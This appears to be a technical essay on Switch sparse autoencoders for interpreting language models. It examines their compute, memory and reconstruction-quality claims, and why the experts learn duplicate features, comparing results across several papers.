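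The learning rate schedule probably made this comparison harder for the Switch SAEs. The learning rate decreases at the end of training, which lowers the dense SAE's final error, but a Switch SAE 20,000 steps into the same schedule has not yet reached that decrease.

However, the wider dictionaries of the Switch SAEs may explain much of the gain. Mudide and colleagues point to an earlier finding that larger language models learn from fewer examples. A dense SAE with 196,608 latents might also need far fewer than 100,000 steps, but each step would take about eight times as much computation as a step of the eight-expert Switch SAE. The experiment therefore does not establish that routing makes each latent learn faster.

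### Memory for scores and memory for weights

Routing also reduces the memory needed for pre-activations. For each activation, a Switch SAE stores $M/N$ scores and $N$ router logits instead of $M$ scores.

Routing does not change the amount of memory the weights take, since any expert may be needed for the next activation. Training with the Adam optimiser also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight. With 32-bit numbers and a batch of 8,192 activations, the main memory requirements are as follows.

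| Design | Latents | Scores and router logits | Weights, gradients and averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 24,576 | 768 MiB | 576 MiB | 1,344 MiB |
| 128 experts, width-matched | 24,576 | 10 MiB | 576 MiB | 586 MiB |
| 8 experts, FLOP-matched | 196,608 | 768 MiB | 4,608 MiB | 5,376 MiB |

The router's weights would add at most 1.5 MiB. In the width-matched case, the memory for scores falls by a factor of 128, or about 77 once the router logits are included. Total memory falls by a factor of only 2.3, because the weights now take up nearly all of it. The FLOP-matched Switch SAE needs four times as much memory as its dense baseline. Mudide and colleagues describe memory use in that setting as roughly constant, but this is true only of the pre-activations.

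The recomputation Goodfire tested also saves memory in a dense SAE, but the extra arithmetic makes each training step slower. Routing could save memory without the extra arithmetic, but a Switch SAE chooses latents from only one expert for each input, while the recomputing SAE still chooses from all its latents.

### Did the released code skip the unused experts?

A program can implement a routed SAE's equations without saving any computation. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which develops a later routed design, gives each expert a formula for reconstructing any activation, then uses only the selected expert's result. A program can run the selected expert alone, or it can run all the experts and discard the other results. Both methods give the same reconstruction, but only the first saves computation.

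A commenter on the 2024 forum post looked at the released code and said it appeared to compute every expert's latents and then mask those of the unselected experts. If so, the training runs used far more computation than the scaling graphs showed. An eight-expert Switch SAE in the FLOP-matched comparison would have scored 196,608 latents per activation, eight times as many as its dense baseline.

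The commenter called the claim about FLOPs misleading for this reason, but expected the results to hold for code that skips the unused experts. That seems right, because masking changes neither the reconstruction nor the gradients, apart from small rounding differences, so a program that skipped those experts should learn the same dictionary. The reported errors were therefore measured, but the reported compute is an estimate for a program that does this skipping.

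The same commenter asked whether the Switch SAE had also trained faster in wall-clock time, and suggested comparing the designs in seconds on an H100 GPU, because memory bandwidth might limit training more than arithmetic does. Mudide replied that wider TopK SAEs had taken substantially longer to train on a single GPU, so he believed the encoder's forward pass was a major bottleneck. He was still working on expert parallelism, which places experts on different processors, and hoped it would bring large speedups. The later paper included no wall-clock comparison.

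The slower training of wide SAEs is weak evidence that the encoder takes most of the time, because other parts of the training step also grow with the dictionary. In Goodfire's timings without recomputation, increasing the number of latents 1.5 times, from 524,288 to 786,432, made each step take 1.5 times as long, from 0.255 to 0.384 seconds. This would happen if the encoder took most of the time, but also if the optimiser did, since it has 1.5 times as many weights to update.

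### From fewer operations to less time

To skip the unused experts, a program has to sort the activations in each batch by expert, run each expert on its own group and put the results back in their original order. This sorting and regrouping, called dispatch, takes time that the FLOP count does not include.

One simple method is to loop over the experts. Ewington-Pitsos, another commenter on the forum, wrote such a loop and found it "much more efficient" than an ordinary matrix multiplication over all the latents when the dictionary and batch were large. He gave no timings, but his comment suggests that skipping experts can help in practice. He had also considered copying the right expert's weights for every activation so that one operation could handle the whole batch. With 128 experts of 192 latents, the copied encoder weights for 8,192 activations would contain about 1.2 billion numbers,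 six times the number of scores that routing was meant to avoid storing.

#### Small groups of activations

Dispatch also leaves each expert with a small matrix multiplication. In a dense SAE, the GPU can use each encoder weight for all 8,192 activations in the batch. With the activations split evenly among 128 experts, it uses each weight for only 64. If every number moves between memory and processor once, the dense encoder performs about 1,365 operations per number moved, while an expert's encoder performs about 90. The GPU may then spend more of its time waiting for data.

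Cerebras, which makes AI chips, describes this problem in mixture-of-experts language models. By its estimate, a model with 32 experts needed 62% fewer FLOPs than a dense model and should have reached the same loss about three times as fast, but the speedup did not appear in practice. It attributes this to each expert receiving only a small part of the batch, so the hardware loaded large weight matrices but did little computation with them. Cerebras has a commercial interest in pointing out the limits of other hardware, and its example includes attention layers, which an SAE doesn't have. But the drop in computation per weight comes from routing itself, so it applies to SAEs too.

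A larger batch would restore the work per weight. The batch would need 1,048,576 activations to give each of 128 experts 8,192. The scores would then take 768 MiB, the same as in the dense SAE with its smaller batch, so part of the memory that routing frees could be used to speed up processing. But training on the same number of activations would involve 1/128 as many weight updates, and the SAE might learn less from those activations.

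#### Uneven loads

If the experts are the same size, uneven routing doesn't change the FLOP count, since each activation still passes through one expert. But it can slow each step considerably when the experts run on separate GPUs. If one of 128 experts receives 5% of a batch of 8,192 activations, it has to process about 410 while the average is 64, and the other GPUs have to wait for it before the next step. A single GPU that loops over the experts would lose less time, because the total work stays the same.

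Separate GPUs also have to exchange activations and results, and a FLOP count misses this communication. *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training* (2024) therefore recommends optimising dense and mixture-of-experts language models under identical settings, then comparing them by the time each training step takes, which includes communication. The same test would suit SAEs if the dense baseline used sparse kernels and the routed SAE skipped the computation for its unused experts.

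#### Updating all the weights

Routing doesn't reduce the optimiser's work either. At the end of each step, standard Adam updates every weight, including those in experts that received few or no activations. For each weight, it reads the current value, the gradient and two running averages, then writes back the new value and averages. It therefore moves seven numbers per weight, or about 264 million per step for an SAE with 24,576 latents, whether the SAE is dense or routed.

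The figure is about 2.1 billion for the eight-expert Switch SAE in the FLOP-matched comparison, eight times the figure for its dense baseline. Mudide and colleagues also rescale every decoder column after each step, which takes longer for a wider dictionary. Two SAEs with the same FLOPs per activation can therefore take different amounts of time per step. Since the update happens once per batch, a larger batch would spread this work over more activations.

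Routing may save time more reliably after training, when there is no optimiser to run. Mudide and colleagues expect that monitoring future language models will require running an SAE while the model generates text, and that laboratories may refuse to do this if it slows the model down. For a single activation, a dense SAE with a sparse decoder has to read about 18.9 million weights, while a Switch SAE with 128 experts reads about 270,000, or 70 times fewer, because it uses only one expert. The advantage would shrink if the system handled many texts at once, because together they would use most of the experts.

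### Shrinking the encoder without a router

KronSAE, introduced in *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), reduces the encoder's arithmetic without routing. It divides the encoder into $h$ heads, each of which computes two sets of values, one of size $m$ and one of size $n$. Each pair of values, one from each set, forms a latent, which equals the square root of their product if both are positive and zero otherwise. The width is $M = hmn$, but the encoder needs only $h(m+n)$ projections, so the forward pass takes about $d(h(m+n) + k)$ multiplications instead of $d(M+k)$. At 32,768 latents, KronSAE with 4,096 heads, $m = 2$ and $n = 4$ used 25% fewer encoder projections than a dense encoder and explained 83.4% of the variance. With 1,024 heads, $m = 4$ and $n = 8$, it used 62.5% fewer and explained 82.2%. These savings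 are far smaller than those the formulas give for a Switch SAE with 16 or more experts. KronSAE matched the TopK SAE most closely with $m = 1$, where its encoder does slightly more work than a dense one. But KronSAE needs no dispatch and runs as ordinary large matrix operations. When Kurochkin and colleagues timed full training steps on the same hardware, step time grew more slowly with $d$ for KronSAE than for a TopK SAE. KronSAE can also be combined with routing, because an expert in a Switch SAE still scores all of its own latents. Kurochkin and colleagues built such a version with eight experts, and with $m = n = 4$ its selected expert would need a sixteenth of the dense encoder's projections.

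## How much reconstruction quality is lost?

A Switch SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than a dense TopK SAE with the same number of latents. For the same computation per activation, however, a Switch SAE can have more latents, and Mudide and colleagues found that it reconstructs more accurately than the dense SAE. *Beyond Redundancy* later reported a Switch SAE without this advantage.

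### Results at equal computation

In the FLOP-matched comparison, Mudide and colleagues gave the Switch SAEs two, four or eight experts of 24,576 latents each. The baselines were dense TopK, ReLU and Gated SAEs with 24,576 latents in total. ReLU SAEs, the older kind, limit the number of active latents with a penalty, while Gated SAEs determine separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The Switch SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than all three baselines at every sparsity tested.

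This result suggests that the experts learned partly different latents. If all eight experts had the same 24,576 latents, the router's choice would not matter, and the Switch SAE could do no better than a dense SAE with those latents. But the comparison does not show that routing uses each latent well, because the eight-expert Switch SAE has eight times as many latents as its baselines.

### Results at equal width

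In the width-matched comparison, all the SAEs have 24,576 latents, which the Switch SAEs divide among 16 to 128 experts. At the same L0, the Switch SAEs had a higher error than the TopK SAE but, in most cases, a lower error than the Gated and ReLU SAEs. By the paper's count, which ignores the router, they use up to 128 times less training computation than a dense SAE.

A Switch SAE should reconstruct somewhat less accurately than a TopK SAE, because a dense SAE with the same decoder columns could use any combination of latents that the Switch SAE uses, as well as combinations that draw on several experts. The size of the loss depends on how much those extra combinations improve reconstruction.

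They seem to matter more when more latents are active, because Mudide and colleagues found a smaller gap at low L0. The size of the experts offers an explanation:

| Experts | Latents per expert | Share active at $k = 64$ | Training activations per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 24,576 | 0.26% | 819 million |
| 16 | 1,536 | 4.2% | 51.2 million |
| 32 | 768 | 8.3% | 25.6 million |
| 64 | 384 | 16.7% | 12.8 million |
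| 128 | 192 | 33.3% | 6.4 million |

(The last column assumes that the router divides the activations evenly.)

With 128 experts, each expert has 192 latents. TopK keeps 8 of them when $k = 8$ but all of them when $k = 192$, which makes the expert a fixed linear map. The expert's reconstructions then all lie in a space of at most 192 dimensions, while GPT-2 small's activations have 768. A dense SAE with $k = 192$ can use a different set of 192 directions for every activation.

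The gap also narrows as the dictionary gets wider. This fits the same explanation, since a wider dictionary gives each expert more latents if the number of experts stays the same. With 1,048,576 latents, each of 128 experts would have 8,192, and $k = 64$ would keep fewer than 1% of them. Routing may therefore lose the least accuracy on very wide dictionaries, where it also saves the most computation.

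### Does the loss depend on where the activations come from?

Mudide and colleagues also compared an eight-expert Switch SAE with a TopK SAE at different places in the language model, using $k = 64$ for both. They conclude that routing hardly harms SAEs on the residual stream but does harm those on attention and MLP outputs.

For the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the fraction of variance explained drops from 98.9% to 98.7%, which looks negligible. However, the TopK SAE left only 1.1% of the variance unexplained, so it could not lose many percentage points without becoming far worse. A fairer measure is how much the unexplained part grows:

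$$\text{rise} = \frac{1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{switch}}}{1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{dense}}} - 1,$$

where FVE is the fraction of variance explained. For GPT-2's residual stream, the unexplained part grows from 1.1% to 1.3%, a rise of about 18%. The same calculation for the other places gives the following results.

| Source of the activations | Rise in unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 18% |
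| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 28% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 15% |

By this measure, the sites differ much less than they do in the raw scores. The percentage increase in error from routing is about one and a half times as large on attention outputs as on the residual stream. The gap is wider in the raw scores because the dense SAEs start with different amounts of error. A 20% increase adds two percentage points of unexplained variance if the dense SAE leaves 10% unexplained, but only 0.2 points if it leaves 1%.

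Even the remaining difference is uncertain, because the published scores have only three decimal places. So little variance is left unexplained on GPT-2's residual stream that, from rounding alone, the true rise in unexplained variance could be anywhere from about 9% to 29%. The rise might therefore be as large as on the attention output, or only a third as large.

Kurochkin and colleagues' TopK SAE explained 85.2% of the variance with 64 active latents, 83.7% with 50 and 80.9% with 32. Reducing $k$ from 64 to 50 thus increased the unexplained variance by about 10%, and reducing it to 32 increased it by about 29%. If GPT-2 behaved in the same way, the 18% rise from using eight experts would be about the same as the effect of removing between a fifth and a half of the active latents. A researcher could make up for the loss by raising $k$, but would then have more latents to interpret for each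 token.

#### Effects on the language model's predictions

Loss recovered also falls on the residual stream, but Mudide and colleagues found larger falls for the MLP and attention outputs. This difference seems to support their conclusion about the sites, but the same increase in loss produces a smaller fall in loss recovered on the residual stream, because zeroing the activation there does far more damage than zeroing an MLP or attention output.

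For example, suppose a dense SAE's reconstruction increases the language model's loss by 0.080 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) at each of two sites, and routing raises the increase to 0.096 nats at both. If zeroing the first site adds 8 nats to the loss, loss recovered falls from 99.0% to 98.8%. If zeroing the second adds only 0.5 nats, loss recovered falls from 84.0% to 80.8%. The second fall is 16 times as large, although routing harms the predictions equally at both sites.

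The increase in loss itself would be easier to compare. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this increase the splice cost and reports it for dense SAEs on nine language models. The increase was 0.081 nats on GPT-2, which has a loss of 3.958 nats when unmodified, and 0.089 nats on Gemma-2-2B. Equivalent figures for a Switch SAE would show how much routing harms the predictions at each site, regardless of how much zeroing the activations there raises the loss.

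The same measurements show that a single direction can account for much of the degradation from splicing in an SAE. The paper also tested a bypass that restores the activation's first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. This reduced the degradation by 8.3% on GPT-2 and 4.7% on Gemma-2-2B, but by 43.8% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The fraction of variance explained can also mislead when a few directions carry most of the variance. An SAE can then score well by reconstructing those directions accurately, and a small drop in the score can hide larger losses in the others.

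### Possible causes of the loss

Mudide and colleagues point to duplicate features as a cause of the loss, since duplicates use up latents that could have represented something else. Routing also divides the training data, so each expert trains on fewer examples and may learn worse latents. With 128 experts and an even split, each expert gets only 6.4 million of the 819 million activations.

In the width-matched comparison, the average latent gets as much training in a Switch SAE as in a dense one, because a TopK SAE updates only the latents that are active. An SAE with $k = 64$ activates latents about 52 billion times over the whole of training. If 24,576 latents share these activations, each is active about 2.1 million times on average, with or without a router.

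Dividing the data among experts harms features that occur in all kinds of text. Suppose a feature such as "this word is plural" is present in 2.1 million of the training activations. In a dense SAE, one latent can learn from all of them. If the router spreads them evenly over 128 experts, each expert has to learn its own version from about 16,400 examples. A feature present in only 10,000 activations would leave each expert with about 78. But if the router sends nearly all of a feature's examples to one expert, the latent there loses almost none of its training data.

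The two explanations are connected, because the features whose training examples are split among the most experts are also the ones that several experts must represent. Longer training would improve each copy of a duplicated feature but would not free the latents that the extra copies occupy. Training a width-matched Switch SAE for several times as many steps would therefore show how much of the gap comes from a shortage of examples.

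In the FLOP-matched comparison with eight experts and $k = 64$, the average latent was active about 267,000 times during training, an eighth as often as in the dense baseline. The Switch SAE still reconstructed better, so with eight experts the benefit of a wider dictionary outweighed the reduction in training per latent.

Some of the loss may come from errors in the size of the expert's output rather than from what the latents represent, because multiplying by the router probability makes the output too large for some activations and too small for others. If the size is wrong by a fraction $s$, the additional error is about $s^2$ of the variance, provided that the shared bias is close to the average activation. On GPT-2's residual stream, the whole gap between the Switch and TopK SAEs is about 0.2% of the variance. A typical size error of 4.5% would be enough to produce this gap, since 0.045²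 is about 0.002.

Researchers could test this with the option in labml's Switch layer that leaves the output unscaled. Any remaining gap would have to come from the latents or the router's choices.

### A Switch SAE that did not beat a much smaller TopK SAE

*Beyond Redundancy* trained SAEs using the same GPT-2 layer, text collection and number of steps as Mudide and colleagues. Its Switch SAE had 32 experts of 768 latents each, while its TopK and Gated baselines had 768 latents in total to match the Switch SAE's computation. The Switch SAE stored 32 times as many latents as the TopK SAE, but its reconstruction error was no lower.

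The Switch SAE did worse still on biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult exam questions, especially with 32 or more active latents. It also recovered less of the language model's loss than the TopK SAE on these questions, mainly in the same range. All the SAEs were trained on general web text, and the unfamiliar subject may have led the router to choose unsuitable experts, which can't happen in a dense SAE because it has no router.

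| | Mudide and colleagues, FLOP-matched | Mudide and colleagues, width-matched | *Beyond Redundancy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2, 4 or 8 | 16, 32, 64 or 128 | 32 |
| Latents per expert | 24,576 | 1,536 to 192 | 768 |
| Latents in the TopK baseline | 24,576 | 24,576 | 768 |
| Weight of the balancing loss | $\alpha d$ | $\alpha d$ | $\alpha$ |
| Error compared with TopK | Lower | Higher | Not lower |

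The Switch SAEs that did better at equal computation in the 2024 experiments had a few large experts, while the one in *Beyond Redundancy* had many small ones. A Switch SAE might gain from extra width only when its experts are large. Each expert also receives a smaller share of the training data when there are 32 experts than when there are eight.

The results are still hard to reconcile, because Mudide and colleagues trained a Switch SAE with the same layout, 32 experts of 768 latents each. In their width-matched comparison, Switch SAEs mostly beat Gated SAEs with 24,576 latents. If a TopK SAE with 768 latents does at least as well as the Switch SAE, it should also beat most of those Gated SAEs, which are 32 times as wide. That would be surprising, since extra width usually lowers the error. It seems more likely that the two Switch SAEs differed in quality despite having the same layout.

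*Beyond Redundancy* attributes the poor result to duplicate features. Duplication could explain why the Switch SAE gained nothing from its extra latents, but duplication alone doesn't explain why it did worse than the TopK SAE on the biomedical questions. If every expert had learned the same 768 latents as the TopK SAE, the Switch SAE would have matched it, apart from any error in the size of its output. A shortage of latents to choose from doesn't explain the difference either, because both SAEs select from 768.

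The balancing loss might explain part of the difference. Mudide and colleagues multiply it by $\alpha d$, while *Beyond Redundancy* multiplies it by only $\alpha$. With the same $\alpha$ and activations of 768 numbers, the second formula would give balancing 1/768 of the weight, and a few experts could end up with most of the activations. However, the two weightings would be the same for equal $\alpha$ if the code for *Beyond Redundancy* trained on the average squared error instead of the sum. Mudide and colleagues sum the squared errors over all 768 numbers, so dividing their whole loss by $d$ gives the average squared error plus $\alpha$ times the balancing loss. *Beyond Redundancy* writes its training loss as a sum but defines its error measure as an average. It states neither its value of $\alpha$ nor its batch size.

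*Beyond Redundancy* also found signs of a training problem. In a separate experiment that varied the number of active experts, runs with one active expert were unstable and had high errors, while runs with two or more were much more accurate. The paper presents this as evidence for its design, which activates several experts. But Mudide and colleagues also used one active expert, and their SAEs beat TopK SAEs at every sparsity in the FLOP-matched comparison, so a single active expert doesn't always make training unstable. A poorly chosen learning rate or balancing weight could have worsened the instability in *Beyond Redundancy*.

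Each paper compares its own design with baselines that its authors had less reason to tune. Both papers used the same language model, layer, training text and number of steps, so their disagreement must come from something else, possibly the number and size of the experts, the balancing loss, the batch size or other details of the code. Training a 768-latent TopK SAE with Mudide and colleagues' code and comparing it with their 32-expert Switch SAE would help narrow down the cause. If the small TopK SAE did better, the advantage at equal computation would probably depend on having large experts. If it did worse, the likely cause would be the way *Beyond Redundancy* trained its Switch SAE.

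### Tests on other models and benchmarks

The closest independent check comes from Kurochkin and colleagues, who trained Switch SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same layer and number of experts (eight) as Mudide and colleagues' comparison. They trained on different text, educational web pages, and used an auxiliary loss. They wanted to test whether a Switch SAE could use their encoder, which needs less compute, and they plot the results without comparing Switch and TopK SAEs numerically. The experiment shows that another group could train Switch SAEs on a model larger than GPT-2 small, but it doesn't provide a second estimate of the 15% rise in unexplained variance.

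Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, divide a dictionary according to the experts inside Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a newer and larger mixture-of-experts model. As of October 2026, there was still no direct comparison on this model. Bistras and Johnson list a learned router like the Switch SAE's among the experiments still to be done, and they have not measured loss recovered for their own design.

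Standard benchmark results would make it easier to compare Switch SAEs with other designs. *SAEBench* (2025) measures loss recovered and tests how interpretable and useful the latents are. It recommends training several SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing them with closely matched baselines, because many of the scores change with sparsity. By that standard, Mudide and colleagues' comparison of sites is limited because it uses only $k = 64$, though their main comparisons on GPT-2's residual stream cover a range of sparsities.

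The SAEs published with the benchmark don't include a routed design. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists 252 SAEs, covering seven architectures at three widths and six sparsity levels on two language models, one of which is Gemma-2-2B. The architectures include ReLU, Gated and TopK, the three dense designs that Mudide and colleagues used as baselines. The widest SAEs have about 65,000 latents. A researcher could train a few eight-expert Switch SAEs of that width, with about 8,200 latents per expert, at different sparsities and compare them with the published dense SAEs.

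## Why do experts learn duplicate features, and how many?

Features occur together in text, but the router of a Switch SAE sends each activation to only one expert. That expert needs a latent for every feature in the activations it receives, even if another expert already has one. Mudide and colleagues propose this explanation for the duplicates they found.

### Two features and two experts

Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0, 1). Some activations contain only A, some only B, and some both in varying proportions. A dense SAE with $k = 2$ needs just two latents to reconstruct all of them.

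Suppose a Switch SAE has two experts, and some activations contain feature A, some contain feature B, and some contain both. The expert that receives the activations with both features, say expert 1, needs a latent for each. The router could send all the other activations to expert 1 too, but the load-balancing loss discourages leaving expert 2 unused. If the router sends the activations with only B to expert 2, that expert needs its own latent for B, and the SAE stores three latents for two features.

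If there is no room for a third latent, the SAE loses accuracy instead of learning a duplicate. For example, suppose a Switch SAE has two experts with one latent each, and the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common. Expert 2 can reconstruct (0, 1) exactly, but expert 1 has to use a single direction for both (1, 0) and (1, 1). The best direction is about (0.85, 0.53). Ignoring the router's scaling, the average squared error over the three activations is then about 0.13, while a dense SAE with two latents and no routing has an error of zero.

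A feature can also occur with two others that never occur together. If A occurs with B, and B occurs with C, the router might send the first combination to expert 1 and the second to expert 2, so both experts need B. The router could avoid all duplicates without losing accuracy only if the features fell into separate groups and no activation contained features from two groups. Language doesn't divide this way, because a word in a chemistry textbook and a word in a football report can both be plural nouns at the start of a sentence.

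### Features found in nearly all text

Features that occur everywhere cause the most duplication when features are divided among experts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in unrouted SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Some of these latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others track parts of speech.

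To test whether frequently active latents are accidents of training, researchers removed the directions these latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer frequently active latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect. The language model itself therefore seems to carry signals present in a large share of its activations.

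When activations are split evenly among $N$ experts, each expert receives $1/N$ of them, so a feature present in a fraction $q$ of activations must reach at least $\lceil qN \rceil$ experts. If each of those experts represents the feature with its own latent, the dictionary contains at least $\lceil qN \rceil$ copies of it.

| Activations that contain the feature | Latents needed with 16 experts | Latents needed with 128 experts |
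|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 13 |
| 50% | 8 | 64 |
| 100% | 16 | 128 |

The actual number could be much higher, because the router would reach this minimum only by grouping activations according to that one feature, and it can't do that for many features at once.

Extra copies of common features take up much more of the dictionary when the experts are many and small. If 100 features occur in nearly all text, a Switch SAE with 16 experts and 24,576 latents needs 15 extra copies of each, or 1,500 extra latents (6.1% of the width). With 128 experts, it would need 12,700 extra latents (51.7%), leaving each expert only 92 of its 192 latents for other features. The FLOP-matched SAE with eight experts and 196,608 latents would need only 700 extra latents (about 0.4%).

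A feature that has the same strength in every activation needs no latent, because the shared bias can represent it. A feature that varies in both directions may need two latents per expert. Sun and colleagues found that frequently active latents tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions, so two latents cover one line. A Switch SAE with 16 experts could need 32 latents to cover the same line.

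Commenters on the forum post by Mudide and colleagues predicted this duplication. One pointed out that using one expert at a time could force every expert to learn the layer's very common features, if it has any. Another suggested keeping one expert always active, which should remove some of the repetition. Mudide agreed that routing to a single expert forces redundant features and said he would try the suggestion.

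If there are 100 common features, the always-active expert could hold one latent for each, and each of the 16 routed experts could shrink from 1,536 latents to 1,436. The SAE would still score 1,536 latents per activation, but it would represent the same features with 23,076 latents instead of 24,576.

### How many latents have a close match?

Mudide and colleagues looked for duplicates by measuring the cosine similarity between decoder columns, which is 1 for columns that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular columns. They then calculated the share of latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour in the dictionary was above 0.9.

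This share was about zero in TopK SAEs and between 5% and 10% in Switch SAEs, where it fell at larger L0. Chance can't explain matches this close, because two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Average similarity to the nearest neighbour showed the same pattern, so the difference between the designs does not depend only on the 0.9 threshold.

Sun and colleagues' observations fit the low figure for TopK SAEs. They saw no nearly identical pairs among the frequently active latents of their unrouted SAEs, although these are the latents that a routed SAE would benefit most from duplicating.

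Mudide and colleagues also compared whole experts in a Switch SAE with 16 experts and an L0 of 64. For reference, they split a TopK SAE into random blocks of latents, which had a similarity of about 0.2 to one another. Every pair of experts was more similar than that. This would be expected if all the experts needed some of the same features, but not if they had divided the features cleanly. Some experts were still fairly distinct from the others, so they had not all learned the same dictionary.

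A third piece of evidence is a t-SNE map of the Switch SAE's encoder rows. t-SNE places vectors on a flat page and tries to keep close neighbours close. The map contains small, tight groups of copies. This adds to the decoder comparison because similar encoder rows suggest that the copies also respond to similar inputs. But t-SNE distorts distances, especially between groups, so the map can't replace a count of the duplicates.

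*Beyond Redundancy* uses the same 0.9 threshold and also finds high duplication with one active expert and less with two or more. It also gives more direct evidence about the cause. When the researchers passed 1,500 past-tense verbs through an SAE with one active expert, the verbs were spread widely over the experts instead of concentrating in a few. Each expert that receives these verbs would then need its own past-tense latent or have to reconstruct them without one.

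Another of the paper's tests is less convincing. It counts how many active latents pairs of verb tokens share in SAEs with 64 experts. With one active expert per token, most pairs shared none. The paper attributes this to extreme redundancy, where similar tokens activate different copies of the same features. However, tokens routed to different experts can't share a latent, whatever those experts have learned. If the router spread the verbs evenly over the 64 experts, about 98% of pairs would share no latents even if the dictionary had no duplicates.

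These measurements come from SAEs on GPT-2, so the amount of duplication on larger models is uncertain. As of October 2026, Bistras and Johnson had not measured it in their dictionaries for Gemma 4, and they propose counting the duplicated features next.

### What the 0.9 threshold counts

The share of latents with a close match is larger than the share that an SAE could do without. If a feature has 16 copies, the measure counts all 16, but only 15 are surplus. If it has two copies, the measure counts both, but only one is surplus. When a fraction $f$ of the latents has a close match and each duplicated feature has $g$ copies,

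$$\text{surplus share} = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right).$$

In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, a measured share of 10% means about 2,458 latents have a close match. These could be 1,229 features with two copies each, which would make 5% of the dictionary surplus, or about 154 features with a copy in each of 16 experts, which would make 9.4% surplus. The two cases have different remedies, because a small always-active expert could hold 154 common features with little extra compute but would need to be almost as large as a routed expert to hold 1,229. Reporting the sizes of the groups of matching latents, as well as the total share, would show which case is closer to the truth.

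#### Where to draw the line

A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. A latent that replaced another at that angle would miss 19% of the squared length of the other's contribution, compared with about 10% at a similarity of 0.95 and 36% at 0.8. There is no natural cutoff at which two latents become the same, so the measured share of duplicates depends on the threshold, and a stricter threshold would give a lower share.

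The threshold also makes groups hard to define. If latents 1 and 3 each have a similarity of 0.9 to latent 2, their similarity to each other can be as low as 0.62. A researcher counting distinct features has to decide whether these three latents represent one feature or two.

#### Copies that the measure misses

Two experts can represent the same features without having similar columns. Suppose expert 1 has latents in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while expert 2 has latents in the directions (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.87, so the measure counts no duplicates. But if both latents can be active at once, expert 2 can reconstruct every combination of the two features that expert 1 can. For example, it reconstructs (1, 0) by giving its latents values of about 1.73 and 1.

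Expert 2 uses two active latents here for a single feature, which is practical only when $k$ is large. This may partly explain why measured duplication falls at larger L0. As more latents become active, experts can more easily represent the same features with different sets of directions, so measured duplication could fall even if the experts overlapped just as much. Comparing the spaces that groups of latents span, instead of individual columns, could test this.

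#### Copies and variants

Some close matches may represent slightly different things. One commenter on the forum post worried about an activation that contains two unrelated features, such as being inside a parenthesis and planning a coup. If the features belonged to different experts, the SAE would show only one of them. The commenter guessed that each expert was learning similar but slightly specialised features, so the expert for parentheses might also have a latent for words related to coups. That latent could closely resemble the coup latent in another expert and still carry some information of its own.

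Latents with the same apparent meaning can also sit inside one expert. In its analysis of the word "apples", *Beyond Redundancy* gives two latents in expert 50 the same label, for Apple the company and its iOS software. Co-occurrence can't explain this pair, because an expert needs only one latent for a feature, wherever else that feature appears. The labels are based on the five tokens that activated each latent most, so the two may differ on weaker examples.

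Close neighbours could also represent different points on a feature manifold, which is a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of lying along one direction. If 14 latents were evenly spaced around a circle, each would have a similarity of about 0.9 to its neighbours, and the measure would count them all as duplicates. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that, under some conditions, large numbers of latents could accumulate on common manifolds. It does not establish whether this happens in practice, and in its toy experiments, SAEs did not cover a manifold in this way when its points also varied in their distance from the origin. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 had almost no close matches, so manifolds probably explain few of the matches in the Switch SAEs, unless routing leads different experts to learn slightly different points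 on the same manifold.

To tell copies from variants, a researcher would need to look at what the latents detect. One way would be to switch off the router, score both latents on the same large sample and check whether their scores rise and fall together. Comparing their recorded activations would not help, because latents in different experts are never active on the same token in a Switch SAE.

A test that needs less compute could build on the score Sun and colleagues use to find opposite pairs. The score multiplies the similarity of two latents' encoder rows by the similarity of their decoder columns, so it is also high for duplicates. Counting only pairs in which both similarities are positive would exclude opposite pairs, along with latents that write in the same direction but detect different things.

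### Is 10% duplication enough to explain the loss?

An SAE with 10% surplus latents has the same number of distinct latents as one that is 10% narrower. How much accuracy that costs depends on how quickly reconstruction improves with width, which Gao and colleagues measured for TopK SAEs on GPT-4. In their formula, the error has a part that more latents can reduce and a part that they can't. For a given $k$, the reducible part is proportional to

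$$M^{-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k}.$$

At $k = 64$, the exponent is about −0.19, so removing 10% of the latents multiplies the reducible error by $0.9^{-0.19}$, or about 1.02. The total error grows by a smaller percentage, because the rest of it stays the same.

An increase of 2% or less is far smaller than the rise in unexplained variance from routing with eight experts at the same $k$, which was about 18% on GPT-2's residual stream and 15% on Gemma 2 2B. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a dense SAE would have to lose about 58% of its latents for its reducible error to rise by 18%. Because of rounding, the rise for GPT-2 could be as low as 9%, but even that would correspond to losing about 36% of the latents.

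The formula comes from a different language model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to GPT-2. But 10% duplication could explain the gap only if the error depended on width several times more strongly than the formula predicts. If anything, the estimate overstates the effect of duplication, since it treats every latent with a close match as surplus.

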